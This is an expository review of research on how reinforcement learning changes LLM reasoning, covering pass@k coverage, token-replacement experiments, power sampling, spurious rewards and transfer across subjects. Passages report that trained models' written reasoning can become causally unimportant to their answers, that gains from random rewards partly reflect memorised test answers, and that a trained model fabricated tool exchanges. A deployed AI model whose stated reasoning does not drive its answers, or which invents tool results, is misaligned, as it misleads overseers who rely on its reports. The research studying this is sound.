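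Other experiments also suggest that skills don't combine automatically. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but the models usually still failed problems that needed two of those skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different strategy from the ones used in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. This asymmetry would explain the mixed results.

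### Bringing unsolved problems within reach

If plain reinforcement learning fails on a problem because no attempt succeeds, a developer can supply the first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds, each with three stages:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers sort the problems by how many it needs.
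2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20–43 problems that the model has barely solved or just failed to solve, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but leaves enough solvable ones to learn from.

On five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts in 538 cases. The method made 226 of these solvable but introduced 38 new failures.

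Individual results vary considerably around the averages. Plain reinforcement learning cut Llama's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while the curriculum raised it to 88.0%. But plain reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. The Qwen3-8B result is evidence that plain reinforcement learning can widen coverage.

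The experiment cannot show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, because each model also learned from teacher solutions, 60 to 103 in total. Cai and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on those solutions alone. Distillation is known to widen coverage, so the new methods could have come from the teacher and GRPO could have made them reliable, which is how Cai and colleagues describe the process.

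Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models, the distilled R1 model that Wen and colleagues used as their judge, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt in the curriculum study and 16.7% within 256 attempts. DeepSeek's smallest earlier distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had scored 28.9% with one attempt. A tight length limit or an unsuitable prompt may have lowered this model's scores, in which case some of the later improvement could come from adapting to those conditions.

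*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), a controlled study that Cai and colleagues cite, also supports choosing problems just beyond the model's reach, since it emphasises training at the edge of a model's competence. Controlled studies matter because developers rarely disclose all their pretraining data. When Qwen2.5 solves an old competition problem after a few attempts, outsiders can't tell whether it worked out the solution or remembered it.

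### What should count as new

The claim that every solution already exists in the base model is almost empty unless the number of attempts is limited. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so it also gives every finite text a probability above zero, including a correct proof of any theorem. The same is true of a model with random parameters. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and their claim is about what a base model can do within a realistic number.

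That number has to be part of the definition. Wu and colleagues treat a question as accessible to a model when its chance of success on one attempt exceeds a chosen threshold. An ability is then new if training takes the chance from below the threshold to above it. The difficulty is that researchers can't observe the chance itself. If k attempts all fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

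1 − 0.05^(1/k),

or roughly 3/k. The table applies this to the four studies.

| Study | Failed attempts | Success rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 128 | Up to 2.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | 256 | Up to 1.2% |
| Yue and colleagues, on the AIME | 1,024 | Up to 0.29% |
| Wu and colleagues, on some puzzles | 16,384 | Up to 0.018% |

More attempts lower the smallest success rate a test can detect, but never to zero. The same applies to abilities that training seems to have destroyed, since a trained model that fails 1,024 times may still solve the problem occasionally. Sampling settings can also hide solutions. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability, so a solution that needs one of those tokens cannot appear however many attempts the model makes.

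Suppose a solution has a probability of one in a billion under the base model. The chance of seeing it in 1,024 attempts is about one in a million. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 3 billion attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. In practice, the base model can't solve the problem.

Reinforcement learning is very unlikely to find such a solution by luck either. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If it had made all of them on this one problem without improving, it would have had a 0.5% chance of succeeding even once. If a model solves the problem reliably after training, it must have improved on parts of the solution, or on easier problems that share those parts.

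Training can enable a model to solve new problems without teaching it any new steps. If a problem has 30 steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 98%, the model succeeds 55% of the time. It is then correct to say both that the base model could already perform every step and that training added the ability to solve a problem it would never have solved in practice.

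It is therefore reasonable to call the ability to solve such a problem new, as long as one also says what changed. There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at steps it already knows, and some evidence that it extends the model's ability to combine them. The evidence that it teaches strategies the model never used before training is much weaker, and *OMEGA* provides evidence against this.

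The pass@k comparisons described here all used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and several of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. R1-Zero was about 20 times larger than the largest of these models and was trained for far longer. A larger base model produces a wider range of partial successes for training to build on, so the balance between gains and losses could differ in frontier models.

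## Which changes in the output produce the gain

Reinforcement learning changes a model's output in several ways, and some of these changes may contribute little to its higher scores. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained with GRPO. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer instead of 0.3, and used about twice as many tokens. The researchers imposed these changes on the base model and measured how much of the gain each one recovered.

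They tested the models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. A change that raised the base model's score to 14.66% would recover half the gain.

### Replacing one token in 25

The main experiment combines the two models in a single answer:

1. Both models read the question and the text written so far, and each assigns probabilities to the next token.
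2. The software compares the two models' most probable tokens.
3. If the tokens differ, it adds the trained model's token to the text. If they match, it draws a token from the base model's probabilities, so a less probable one can still appear.
4. Both models read the extended text, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches the limit.

The software used the trained model's token at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times per answer. The hybrid scored 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

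A high recovery is partly a consequence of the rule itself. If both models always wrote their most probable token, the hybrid's answer would be identical to the trained model's. The 4% is more informative, because it shows how rarely the two models' most probable tokens differ given the same text. Each replacement also affects all the text after it. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 6,504 for the trained model and 3,248 for the base model.

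| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Share of pass@1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's most probable token wherever the models differ | 14.74% | 36.67% | 51% |
| Hybrid | 18.44% | 43.33% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% | 100% |

### The opening word

Every hybrid answer began with "Alright". Forcing only that first word on the base model recovered 35% of the gain. The third row of the table tests whether the later replacements help only by making the output less random. Reduced randomness explains part of their benefit, but the trained model's actual choices add another 3.7 points.

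Other experiments found that the opening of an answer had a much larger effect. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. With Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, starting the answer with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. With Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained version.

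When Wang and colleagues trained both models for 300 steps, the probability of these openings rose from 14% to 65% for Olmo and from 4% to 58% for Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text. Zhang and colleagues found that later choices mattered more than the opening, perhaps because they trained for longer and on harder problems. The two studies also used different models and length limits, so it is unclear why their results differ.

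Opening words such as "Okay" get their effect from the training data. In the selected data used late in Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic examples of reasoning open with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of this data and repeated that part of the training. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% without the edit. The opening word therefore works as a learned signal for a certain kind of text. Olmo's earlier training on many written examples of reasoning also matters, since an opening word might improve a base model much less without it.

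### Checking, and when to check

Another explanation is that training makes better use of habits the base model already has. Zhang and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, say that base models already backtrack and verify their work. The Olmo experiment supports this. 97% of the base model's answers that started with "Okay" contained phrases about checking, compared with 5% of those that started with "To".

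Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that reasoning models learn when to use kinds of reasoning that base models can already do. They tried to reconstruct a reasoning model's performance by having the base model write the text while they steered it towards particular kinds of reasoning, using information from the reasoning model. They found that reinforcement learning and distillation teach models fundamentally different things, so their conclusion may not apply to distilled models.

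A problem from the 2025 AIME shows how timing could matter. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The equation splits into two simpler ones, with 51 and 67 solutions. In one answer, the hybrid had added these to get 118. The base model's most probable next token would have started a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check, found that both sets of solutions included (0, 0), and corrected the total to 117. The base model alone failed on all 16 attempts, while the hybrid succeeded on 10.

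A well-placed "Wait" does not always lead to a correct answer. In the hybrid's output on a geometry problem, "Wait" introduced a doubt about a false assumption, but the rest of the solution still relied on that assumption and reached a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting reflective words by fixed rules:

- Forcing "Wait" when the base model started a heading straight after a formula lowered pass@1 from 10.00% to 4.48%.
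- Forcing "Re", the start of words such as "Re-examining", at similar points lowered it to 4.32%.
- Using both rules lowered it to 2.29%.
- Making "Re" more probable without forcing it gave about 8.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

A more flexible rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. All 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model used "Wait" almost six times per answer on average. The effect of "Okay" also depends on its position. With no cue, Olmo scored 38% in this test. Wang and colleagues raised that to about 70% by inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, but accuracy fell to between 23% and 30% when they inserted it in one of the next four paragraphs.

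These failures are consistent with the timing explanation but don't establish it, because most of the replacements were unrelated to checking. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful hybrid answers to problems the base model had failed on every attempt. About 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re". A few pauses could still account for much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would keep only the reflective replacements and compare them with an equal number inserted by rule.

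Finding where to change the output may also be easier than choosing what to write there. A simple classifier that used only the base model's output could locate most of the places where training had substantially changed the predictions, because the base model tended to be uncertain there. However, resampling the text at those places did not improve accuracy. The base model lacked a reliable way to choose what to write next, at least with the methods tested.

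### Sampling more probable answers

If training mostly makes good answers more probable, then sampling the base model's more probable answers should give a similar improvement without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results:

P(x) ∝ p(x)^α.

Here p(x) is the base model's probability of answer x, and they set α = 4. Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it adjusts the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 40% of the time and always continues the same way. It starts with B 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 20%. With the same exponent, lowering the temperature makes the model start with B 84% of the time, whereas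 power sampling makes it start with A 84% of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete answer.

Calculating this exactly would require the probability of every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated it. The model writes 192 tokens. The software then picks a random point in the text, and the model rewrites everything after it. The software keeps either the old or the new version, usually favouring the more probable one. After ten rewrites, the model adds another 192 tokens and the process repeats. On MATH-500, this generated nearly nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once.

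Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a version trained with GRPO. But lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, so considering complete answers added only about 6 of the 25 points. On a set of programming problems outside the GRPO model's training, power sampling scored 57.3% and the GRPO model scored 53.7%.

Zhang and colleagues used a lower temperature for their ordinary samples, so power sampling had less room to improve on them. It added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 across three models, but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. For Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on the 2025 contest rose from 9.58% to 13.75%, but always taking the most probable token gave 13.33%. Accuracy on the 2024 contest fell from 10.00% to 9.58%. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

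The settings may explain part of this failure. The AIME test allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072 but kept the same number of blocks and rewrites, so each block was nearly three times as long. Karan and Du warn that longer blocks need more rewrites. The result is evidence against this version of power sampling on hard problems, but a version with more rewrites might do better.

### Keeping more of the base model's variety

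Base models often catch up with trained ones when given many attempts, and they did on the AIME too. In a larger run with 256 attempts per problem, the 4-billion-parameter base model solved 61.64% of the problems at least once, the trained model 61.40% and the hybrid 67.50%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, and its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the base model solved 68.33%, the trained model 66.82% and the hybrid 72.50%.

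Mixing complete answers from the two models did not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues matched the hybrid's pass@1 by taking 92% of the answers from the trained 4-billion-parameter model and the rest from its base model, but this mixture solved only 61.45% of the problems within 256 attempts. A hybrid can therefore benefit from a trained model's choices without taking on all of that model's loss of variety, and the trained model's own coverage can understate what those choices contribute. But this does not show that training created lines of reasoning the base model lacked, since the hybrid still draws most of its text from the base model.

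The comparison gives each system the same number of attempts, but the hybrid uses more computation because it runs both models for every token. The 256 attempts with the smaller pair took about 1,012 hours of processor time. The hybrid is useful for studying what training changes, but it does not remove the need for that training. The experiments also used only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and limited outputs to 8,192 tokens, an eighth of the maximum in the later part of R1-Zero's training. Long-range planning and correction might matter more in longer outputs.

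### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards don't favour correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the debate that followed *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by Rulin Shao and colleagues. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when the rewards depended only on an answer's format or favoured wrong answers.

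One explanation is that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even with random rewards, because it holds back rare tokens more than probable ones. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write its reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help it solve problems. But other researchers calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains.

Test contamination probably explains part of the gains from random rewards. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and on a benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the uninformative rewards make the model more likely to retrieve memorised answers.

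*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) responds to the concern by training on questions that do not appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This makes it less likely that the model had already seen the training questions, but it can still score well on MATH-500 if it has memorised the test. The same problem affects the power-sampling result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because a memorised solution is likely to be one of the model's most probable answers.

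### Results outside the Qwen family

According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), however, reports a large gain for a partly trained OLMo 2 model. The model was trained on strings of random tokens, with a coin toss deciding each reward, but was still instructed to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning. Its accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. The same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

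A model cannot learn mathematics from random strings, so this improvement must come from better use of what it had already learned. The possible improvement depends on the starting model and the prompt, which could explain why the results conflict. Contamination of MATH-500 is a good reason to distrust the original Qwen scores, but it does not explain every gain from uninformative rewards.

The effect of an opening word extends to Olmo but perhaps not to Llama, since none of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried worked on Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing a few tokens worked more widely. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the hybrid recovered 86.5% of the gain, compared with 26.7% for power sampling. Zhang and colleagues did not test this model on the AIME, which is harder.

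### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

The replacement experiments show that changing the reasoning can change the answer, but they don't show that every trained model relies on the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this reliance in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, during reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, including word sorting, matrix operations and logic puzzles. Their main experiment used an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

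Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests how the answer changes when they cut the reasoning short. After each token k, they make the model answer immediately and record the probability p_k that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with the probability p_T after all T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the eventual answer has a probability of 90% from the start, CIR is zero. If its probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.27 bits. A low score can also be misleading, because a model might find the answer early through essential steps and spend the remaining tokens checking it.

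The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could recover the answer from the written steps. Yu and colleagues removed the final answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. An attempt scores 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. An attempt can therefore score 1 even if some steps are missing or wrong. Sound reasoning could also score 0 if it leaves out details the other model needs when it can't see the question.

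During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, so on those tasks the written reasoning made little difference to the model's answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer the same tasks without writing out any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and final accuracy was about 5 points higher on average. On tasks where at least one measure was high, training with reasoning did 18 points better. This would make sense if the model could already do many of the easier tasks within its layers and needed written steps only for the others.

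Models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B, also scored low on some tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SR generally improved, but CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. By the end of training, the Llama model's entire reasoning on one number puzzle was "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, by contrast, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This agrees with the AIME experiments, in which changing the written text greatly affected accuracy.

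Rewarding only the final answer does not directly encourage a model to write useful steps when it can reach the answer without them. Yu and colleagues found two ways to address this. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to zero, they fine-tuned the model on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning then raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. They also added either measure to the reward, which generally improved both and left accuracy about the same.

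## How far training on mathematics and code carries over to other subjects

Transfer is improvement on kinds of task that the training did not include. It matters for reasoning models because programs can check answers in mathematics and code far more easily than in law or medicine. If training on mathematics also improved legal analysis, developers could improve a model's legal work without having to grade legal answers. Otherwise, they need a way to grade answers in each subject. Experiments on open models with up to 32 billion parameters have found both transfer and losses, and the results depend heavily on the starting model and the training method.

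### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, other kinds of reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group of tests, they averaged each model's relative gains over its base model. They divided the gain outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics to get a transferability index. If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% and its other scores by 10%, the index is 20%.

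Models trained with reinforcement learning had higher indices than those trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), many of which got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. But these models also differed in size, data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, one to imitate correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B and the other using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores on four tests in each group.

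| Tests | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and fact-checking | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Much of the gain in the second row comes from ACPBench, a test of planning, on which the base model scored 10.7% and the model trained with reinforcement learning 65.4%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured 54.3% for the same base model, so the 10.7% may reflect how Huan and colleagues prompted or graded it. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised the average in that row by about 9.5 points and SFT by about 1 point. The index exaggerates the effect further because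 it uses relative gains. The rise on ACPBench counts as a gain of 511%, while a rise from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counts as 35%.

SFT lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, from 69.2% to 42.3%. Researchers call this forgetting, although the model may still have the ability but fail to use it. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, the SFT model's output contained 158 tokens that ranked differently in the base model's predictions, including many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong in a mathematics solution rather than an email. The output of the model trained with reinforcement learning contained 14 such tokens.

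### Learning from the model's own attempts

Unlike SFT on a teacher's solutions, reinforcement learning uses a reward and trains the model on its own attempts. Researchers call training on the model's own attempts on-policy training. The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer to on-policy training, whether the signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. If so, a method like STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, should also transfer well.

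A plausible reason for this is that a model already gives reasonable probability to most of the tokens in its own attempts, so learning from them requires only small changes. A teacher's solution contains many tokens that the student would rarely have written. Learning to imitate them changes the student's predictions more widely, including on requests unrelated to mathematics.

However, SFT on a teacher's solutions can also transfer if it continues long enough. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer as earlier researchers. As training continued to eight passes, scores on several other subjects fell and then rose above those of the base model. The table compares three schedules with the same number of updates.

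| Training | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| 20,480 solutions, one pass | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
| About 2,500 solutions, eight passes | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 solutions, eight passes, larger batches | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |

Eight passes of SFT over the full set raised scores by 19 points in science and 18 in programming. Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning had added 15 and 11 points to the same base model. These results show that gains can transfer without on-policy training, but not that SFT is better, because the two teams measured somewhat different starting scores. On-policy training may still be safer, since a developer who stops SFT early can end up with a model that is worse at everything except mathematics.

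The outcome also depends on the quality of the training solutions and on the model being trained. When Ren and colleagues used lower-quality solutions from a dataset called NuminaMath, the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Good solutions helped weaker models less. Their answers tended to become longer but no more accurate, apparently because the models had copied the style of long reasoning but little of its substance.

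### Which subjects help one another

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models, each trained with reinforcement learning, with the models they were built from. It used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects each model had been trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

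Results varied widely around those averages. Three of the models were programming models of different sizes trained with the same method, Absolute Zero. Outside programming, accuracy rose by 2.6 points in the 3-billion-parameter model, fell by 23.3 in the 7-billion-parameter one and rose by 24.3 in the 14-billion-parameter one. These differences probably depend partly on whether a model gives its answer in a form the grader recognises. Before its developers trained it on finance, another model in the study scored 3.3% on a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, far below what random guessing would score.

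In their own experiment, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Each copy received 40,000 problems in one area: mathematics, programming, or questions that depend on specialist knowledge. Training on mathematics raised accuracy in mathematics by 3.1 points but lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 1.8 points, even though programming improved. Training on programming also lowered scores on the knowledge questions. The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics but worse at the medical, legal and financial tests meant to resemble its training.

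The last result suggests that "knowledge questions" is a poor category. A legal question may depend on how one clause modifies another, and a medical one on knowing which symptoms occur together. Practising one kind helps little with the other. Mathematics and programming have more in common, since a model does better at both when it defines its terms, works through cases and checks intermediate results before using them.

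An experiment by Ren and colleagues supports the idea that such habits can transfer separately from subject knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to Countdown, a game that involves only combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The solutions contain a lot of trial, error and checking. The model's score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench, but its instruction-following got slightly worse.

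Habits like these help only if the model also knows enough about the new subject. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared reinforcement learning in six subjects. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The team attributes this to base models seeing much more mathematics, code and science during pretraining. A model that already knows the relevant chemistry can benefit from checking its work more carefully, but one that has rarely tracked the state of a simulated system has less to build on.

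This tendency has exceptions. Huan et al. and Cheng et al. both found that mathematics training improved Qwen's planning, which also involves tracking how a situation changes with each action.

### The same problems, two different models

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with the same algorithm on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, taken from Huan and colleagues' dataset. On 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell. The table gives scores on seven of the 14 tests before and after 200 training steps.

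| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
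| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Qwen started as a base model, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and began well ahead on several tests. The training raised Gemma's score on the 2024 AIME by only 2.5 points, compared with 18.8 for Qwen, so Gemma had less improvement in mathematics to carry over to other subjects.

Experiments that start from the same model can give conflicting results. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning slightly improved Qwen's instruction-following and raised its score by 5 points on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise false information in an answer. Cheng and colleagues used the same base model and took problems from the same source, but both scores fell by about 7 points. Small differences in training or testing can evidently affect whether other skills improve or decline, as well as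 by how much.

Some losses come from changes in behaviour that a user might easily miss. In one tool-use problem, the model had to request five facts about axolotls. The base Qwen model made one correct call to the tool and stopped. After mathematics training, it made the same call, but then requested the tool's output, invented further exchanges and repeated the call. The grader marked this wrong, although the model had still chosen the right tool.

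Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training raised its CodeContests score from 23.6% to 30.2% and its 2024 AIME mathematics score from 33.1% to 46.2%. Tool use and instruction-following fell slightly further than with mathematics alone, to 20.6% and 56.7%. These results fit Hu and colleagues' finding that mathematics and programming support each other. They also suggest that a wider training mixture prevents forgetting only if it includes tasks similar to those at risk of being forgotten.

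Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on the same teacher's mathematics solutions. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen on ten. Both scored zero on HaluEval, which requires yes-or-no answers, so they must have stopped answering in the required form. This training made only one and a half passes through the data, and Ren and colleagues' results suggest that longer training might have reversed some of the losses. Gemma may have declined more because the teacher was a Qwen model, whose solutions were less like Gemma's own.

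### Problems solved within 1,024 attempts

Transfer can also widen a model's coverage, which is the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Cheng and colleagues measured this with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The clearest gain was on BoxNet, a set of 100 planning puzzles in which the model must work out how to move coloured boxes to their targets. The table gives coverage at 1,024 attempts (pass@1024).

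| Test | Qwen base | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma before | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| CodeContests | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 | 55.7 | 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 100.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 |

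Several of these differences mean little. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so with enough attempts even random guessing would get almost every question right. On the AIME, mathematics training changed Qwen's total by only two of the 30 problems in each year. After training, Qwen no longer solved two of the 2024 problems, but the base model had solved one of them only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once, so chance could explain the loss.

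The BoxNet result is harder to dismiss, and it is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics can enable a model to solve a problem in another subject that it could almost never solve before. On one puzzle, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training, so its success rate was about 0.3% at most. After training, it succeeded 749 times, or 73%. The puzzle requires the model to move one box to a neighbouring square before taking it to its target. In the pair of answers that Cheng and colleagues compared, the model before training delivered only one of the three boxes, so its failure was not due to formatting.

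Yet Gemma's single-attempt accuracy on BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. It gained 1,011 correct answers across 14 newly solved puzzles, about three-quarters of them on the puzzle just described, but lost 2,819 on the 16 puzzles it could already solve. A user who can make many attempts and check them would still be better off.

Training can also make a model lose a method that often worked, even in a subject it practised. One CodeContests problem requires a program that adds up the differences between every pair of numbers in a list of up to 100,000. The Qwen base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list to do so. After training on mathematics and programming, every program the model wrote was too slow.

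### How training changes the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in Qwen's answers before and after mathematics training. They collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same main idea. Another model checked the results.

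After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers.

Those strategies were not necessarily new to the model. If the base model uses a strategy on 5% of its attempts, it will be absent from a sample of 16 attempts about 44% of the time. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would therefore also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7% needs to be compared with how often that happens.

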